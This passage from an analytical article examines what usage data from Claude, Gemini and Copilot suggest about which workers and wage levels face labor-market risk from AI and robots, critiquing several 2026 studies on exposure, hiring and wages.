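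The survey also shows a problem with task labels. Yin and Ogut describe a comparison in which classifiers assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the O\*NET task of editing written material, although only 1.6% of workers have jobs that include it. Many people edit text without being editors. Anthropic's June report puts editors' pay at $37 an hour, or about $77,000 a year, which is within the range where the Claude chart peaks. If Claude's labels have the same bias, a nurse or shop manager polishing an email may be counted as doing an editor's work, which would add to the peak.

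The most direct check on who uses AI would be to break survey answers down by each worker's own earnings. Yin and Ogut break them down by occupation, but the samples for each occupation are often too small to give detailed rates. A handful of earnings bands would need far fewer respondents than hundreds of occupations. The result would still be a different quantity from conversation share, since someone who asks one question a week and someone who works with AI all day both count as weekly users.

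### Which parts recur outside Claude

Low use in physical, low-paid work is the most consistent finding. In 29% of occupations, including fast-food cooks and stockers, Google found no task with at least 25 Gemini users. Manual tasks were more common in those occupations than in the rest. This may change as people send AI more photos and video. Google's sample includes over ten thousand conversations about car mechanics' tasks, such as testing components and inspecting parts for wear. These conversations include images or video more than twice as often as work conversations overall.

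AI use also rises with pay outside Claude, where the rise depends less on software. Financial analysts and market research analysts are among the most over-represented occupations in the Gemini data, alongside software developers. Google left out its paid API and its programming product, so the data probably undercount coding. Even so, programmers alone are unlikely to account for the rise. The software peak seems to be this extreme only in Claude, which Tomlinson and colleagues describe as skewed towards coding and mathematics, whereas ChatGPT is used more for writing.

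The fall at the top has much less support. Copilot's low scores for executives and doctors point to one, but they measure where AI could help rather than how much people in those jobs use it. Google's line can't show a fall even if there is one.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all study products they sell, so each has a commercial interest in showing that its assistant does valuable work. Anthropic publishes the data behind its reports, which allowed Yin and Ogut, who work outside the company, to examine them. Anyone could combine those files with current wage and employment figures and redraw the chart for every release. But outsiders can't repeat the earlier step, in which Claude reads private conversations and assigns each one to a task.

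## What the pattern implies for labor-market risk

Conversation share shows what work people bring to Claude, but not whether anyone loses a job or earns less as a result. Usage data can support three different conclusions about risk. The first is that risk rises with use, so well-paid knowledge workers face the most. The second is that much of the use helps workers, so heavy use isn't necessarily a bad sign. The third is that the harm falls on younger or lower-paid people within the exposed occupations. The best evidence so far is for slower hiring of young people, but it is tentative, and the evidence of harm to low-paid workers is weaker.

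### The case that well-paid knowledge workers are most at risk

In March 2026, two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, published a measure meant to track risk more closely than conversation share does. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) presented it as an early-warning system for a possible white-collar jobs bust.

Massenkoff and McCrory call their measure observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one a language model could speed up and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Fully automated use gives the task full weight, and augmentative use gives it half. They then average the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by the time it takes. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week entering data, which software built on Claude does by itself, 30% drafting letters with Claude, and 30% greeting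 visitors. The clerk's observed exposure is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%.

Unlike conversation share, this measure stops growing once a task has enough use to count. After that, more requests to fix code don't raise programmers' score. The measure also includes first-party API traffic, where companies automate customer service.

Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more, on average, than the 30% of workers whose occupations had no observed exposure. They were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree (17.4% versus 4.5%). These figures come from August to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the differences.

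The 47% pay gap fits the idea that risk is concentrated among well-paid workers, but it compares only two groups. The unexposed group includes cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, so almost any group of office workers would earn more. Because the comparison leaves out the 45% of workers in between, it can't show whether exposure peaks partway up the wage scale, as conversation share does, or keeps rising with pay.

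The ranking of occupations is more mixed than the average suggests. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and data entry keyers. Programmers average $48 an hour in Chanoi and Bangert Drowns' data, while the other two typically earn around $20. Accounting for the number of workers in each occupation shifts the picture further towards lower pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the asset manager Apollo Global Management, found 11 occupations with observed exposure of at least 50%, which together employ 3.7% of US workers. Customer service representatives make up 1.7% of US workers, almost half of that group and about seven times as many as programmers, who make up 0.24%.

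Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their measure with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower, a relationship they describe as slight. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than an unexposed one. They found no such link for theoretical exposure alone, which suggests that usage data add useful information.

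### What Anthropic's scenarios assume

Anthropic has also modeled what more capable AI could do to wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) splits US workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. It calculates outcomes for 2030 under three sets of assumptions about what AI can do and how widely firms adopt it, and reports wages relative to an economy without AI.

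| Scenario | Wages in cognitive occupations | Wages in all other occupations | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | +1.1% | 2.9% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | +5.9% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |

The 11.5% loss is relative to the wages cognitive workers would otherwise have reached through raises. Their wages end up only slightly below their mid-2026 level. Other workers gain because cheaper knowledge work raises demand for what they do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, uses construction as an example. If firms can produce designs and permits faster, they may start more building projects and need more builders.

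Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the split between losers and winners comes largely from their assumptions. They assume that AI affects only cognitive tasks, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics. They also give everyone in a group the same wage, so a customer service representative and a surgeon count as identical workers. The model therefore can't show whether risk peaks among upper-middle earners, as Claude use does. Some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all.

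### High use and few layoffs

If an accountant finishes a report faster with Claude, the employer might cut staff, take on more clients, or let the accountant do a better job. Usage data look the same in all three cases. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026) summarized Anthropic's latest figures as showing that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory allow for this by giving augmentative use half weight, but they assumed that weight rather than estimating it from what happened to workers.

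In the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, the unemployment gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and the unexposed group has barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. The estimated change is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This reassurance is limited by the method's sensitivity, since Massenkoff and McCrory say it can detect effects only down to roughly one percentage point. It would have detected a white-collar version of the Great Recession, in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. But that group is a quarter of the US workforce of 170 million, or about 42 million people, so some 400,000 of them could have lost work without producing a clear signal. The method would also miss a rise in unemployment that affected both groups equally.

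Interviews with employers help explain why unemployment has stayed flat. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, November 2026) reports on conversations at 58 companies that use Claude, which described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the hiring cuts were at companies that planned to expand with fewer new recruits than they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

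These numbers can't be extended to the whole economy. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies from among its own customers, for range rather than representativeness. Managers may also credit AI for hiring cuts they would have made anyway. Still, the interviews are a good reason not to treat steady unemployment as proof that nobody is worse off. Faisal also reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were hurt first, and a survey of US households doesn't cover contractors in other countries.

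AI use that helps one worker can hurt another. In one of Neely's examples, a company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query databases themselves with AI. An executive refining a query with Claude looks like augmentation in usage data, but it has the same effect as automation on the analyst who would have had the job, and who may never have used Claude.

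### Fewer openings for young workers

Slower hiring should affect people looking for a first job before it affects people who already have one. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many 22-to-25-year-olds started a new job each month, separately for the most exposed occupations and the unexposed ones. The two series began to separate in 2024. The rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while the rate for exposed occupations fell by around half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

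Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations didn't rise, but it might not rise even if AI were keeping them out of those jobs. Someone who has never held a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and someone who gives up looking or goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found a similar pattern in payroll data. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16%, which they attributed mostly to slower hiring rather than to people leaving or losing jobs. The two findings are compatible in size because people spend only four years in that age group, so a lasting 14% cut in hiring, with departures unchanged, could eventually reduce its employment by a similar percentage. Anthropic (2026) cites the Stanford work in its economic policy framework as early evidence of weaker job growth for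 entry-level workers.

The drop in hiring has other possible explanations. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to education, and that surveys record job changes less reliably than employment. The 2022 baseline also matters because employers were hiring unusually fast that year, especially in technology. A return to normal hiring would reduce entry into programming jobs even if AI had no effect. It would explain less well why hiring of workers over 25 shows no decline, although many companies cut junior positions first when they reduce hiring.

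Anthropic is an extreme example of the same shift. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the junior share of technical hiring shrank as staff handed more work to AI agents. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, reports that this share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Over the same period, junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff.

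Anthropic tripled in size in about a year. If its technical staff grew at the same rate, it would now employ about twice as many junior technical workers as before. Most employers don't triple in size, so the same shift away from junior workers elsewhere would mean fewer junior jobs. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

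### Whether lower-paid workers bear the cost

The claim that AI hurts lower-paid workers in exposed occupations rests mainly on two studies of wages. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, split each occupation's conversation share into automated and augmentative parts. After controlling for the other part and for workers' characteristics, they found that more automated use was associated with 2.3% lower hourly wages and more augmentative use with 2.5% higher wages. The ten occupations in which augmentation most exceeded automation paid an average of $55 an hour, while the ten in which automation exceeded augmentation paid $33, below the overall average of $37.62.

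The study compares different occupations at about the same time, so it can't separate an effect of AI on pay from differences in how people in well-paid jobs use Claude. Chatbots aren't the reason postsecondary teachers earn $51 an hour, for example. The pattern therefore doesn't show that AI raises some people's pay and lowers others'.

The size of the estimates is also doubtful. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns describe them as the change in wages for each 1% increase in exposure. Taken literally, this implies that an occupation with twice the automated use would have wages about 80% lower. The two kinds of use also rise and fall together across occupations, and a regression on such closely related measures can easily produce large estimates with opposite signs that nearly cancel out. The simple averages of $55 and $33 are easier to trust. They suggest that lower-paid exposed work is more likely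 to involve delegation to Claude, which is a plausible reason for concern about future pay.

Edlich and Slok compared occupations' real wages in 2015–2022 with those in 2023–2025 and estimated that wages in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 6.7% behind the rest. The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 2.8% in the best-paid quarter, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. They found no effect on overall employment and concluded that firms were capturing the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff.

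The main estimate depends heavily on the cut-off for high exposure. It is 6.7% with a cut-off of 50%, but shrinks to 1.9% with a cut-off of 40% and to 1.7% with a cut-off of 60%, where it is no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok say their main result sits between the other two, but it is more than three times as large as either. If AI were depressing pay, the effect should grow as the group narrows to the most exposed occupations.

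A possible explanation is that the main regression didn't use a cut-off. Edlich and Slok report a separate estimate for blue-collar work, which a simple division into high and low exposure couldn't have produced because none of their 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If the regression used the exposure score itself, 6.7% is the predicted gap between an occupation with no exposure and one with complete exposure. No occupation is close to complete exposure, and for one with a score of 60% the gap would be about 4%.

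The method also assumes that, without AI, wages in exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved in parallel. If pay in exposed occupations was already growing more slowly in 2015–2019, the continuation of that trend would look like an effect of AI. The midpoints of the two periods are five and a half years apart, so even a steady shortfall of 1.2 percentage points a year since 2015, with no change when ChatGPT arrived, would produce the full 6.7%.

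Edlich and Slok's own figures for 2022 to 2024 give some reason to suspect an older trend. The table shows the five occupations with the highest observed exposure.

| Occupation | Observed exposure (%) | Change in employment (%) | Change in real wages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75 | −17.2 | −6.1 |
| Customer service representatives | 70 | −5.3 | +2.6 |
| Data entry keyers | 67 | −14.0 | +3.2 |
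| Medical records specialists | 67 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Market research analysts | 65 | +7.8 | +2.1 |

Across all 321 occupations, real wages rose by an average of 0.36% in those two years. Four of the five most exposed occupations did better than that, including the two lowest-paid ones, and only the well-paid programmers did worse. This is hard to reconcile with AI pushing down pay mainly at the bottom from 2023. At least part of the gap probably opened earlier, or in 2025.

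The pandemic makes the result for the lowest-paid quarter especially uncertain. Restaurants and other employers of low-paid, in-person staff raised wages quickly in the tight labor market that followed, so low-paid desk workers could have fallen behind cooks and waiters for that reason alone. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that post-pandemic changes may have affected their estimates.

AI's effect on pay may depend on which tasks it takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, in which automating the less expert tasks of an occupation raises the pay for the job that remains, and automating the expert tasks lowers it. Google found that Gemini use is concentrated in less specialized tasks, which would, on this account, favor people who keep their jobs in highly skilled occupations. Data entry keyers, by contrast, have few expert tasks that would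 remain. There is therefore a sound mechanism behind the concern about lower-paid workers, though the wage data don't yet show this effect.

### Whether low AI use makes physical work safe

Cooks and dishwashers have no observed exposure because a text model can't do their main tasks. That protects them from direct competition with Claude, but not from other machines. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) extends the task-by-task approach to robots, defined as autonomous machines that sense and act. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, according to the Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). Robots can already do about three quarters of that work, or 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings such as a purpose-built assembly line.

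The workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, which is nearly the reverse of the group most exposed to Claude. Driving and warehouse jobs rank high in robot exposure, while nursing and general repair rank low. Robots and language models together could do tasks that account for about 80% of working time. A chart of combined exposure by wage would therefore drop much less at the low end than the inverted U does.

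For now, cost protects most physical workers. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot can weld, for example, but automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders to inspect them, would cost about five times as much as a human welder.

If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, it will take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than human workers for 10% of tasks. Prices would fall by about 70% over that period, but the same drop would take only about 12 years if they fell by 10% a year. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment did worse in jobs that were more exposed to robots, although many of the more exposed jobs also faced competition from imports.

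AI could also affect physical workers through the job market. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, employment outside the cognitive occupations grows by 4.6% as displaced office workers look for other jobs. Wages there still rise because demand grows faster than the supply of workers. But the model's wage gains depend on how readily the economy adds machines, buildings and other capital. If it adds capital much less readily, average wages in the "extreme" scenario are 9.2% below the path without AI, instead of 9.7% above it.
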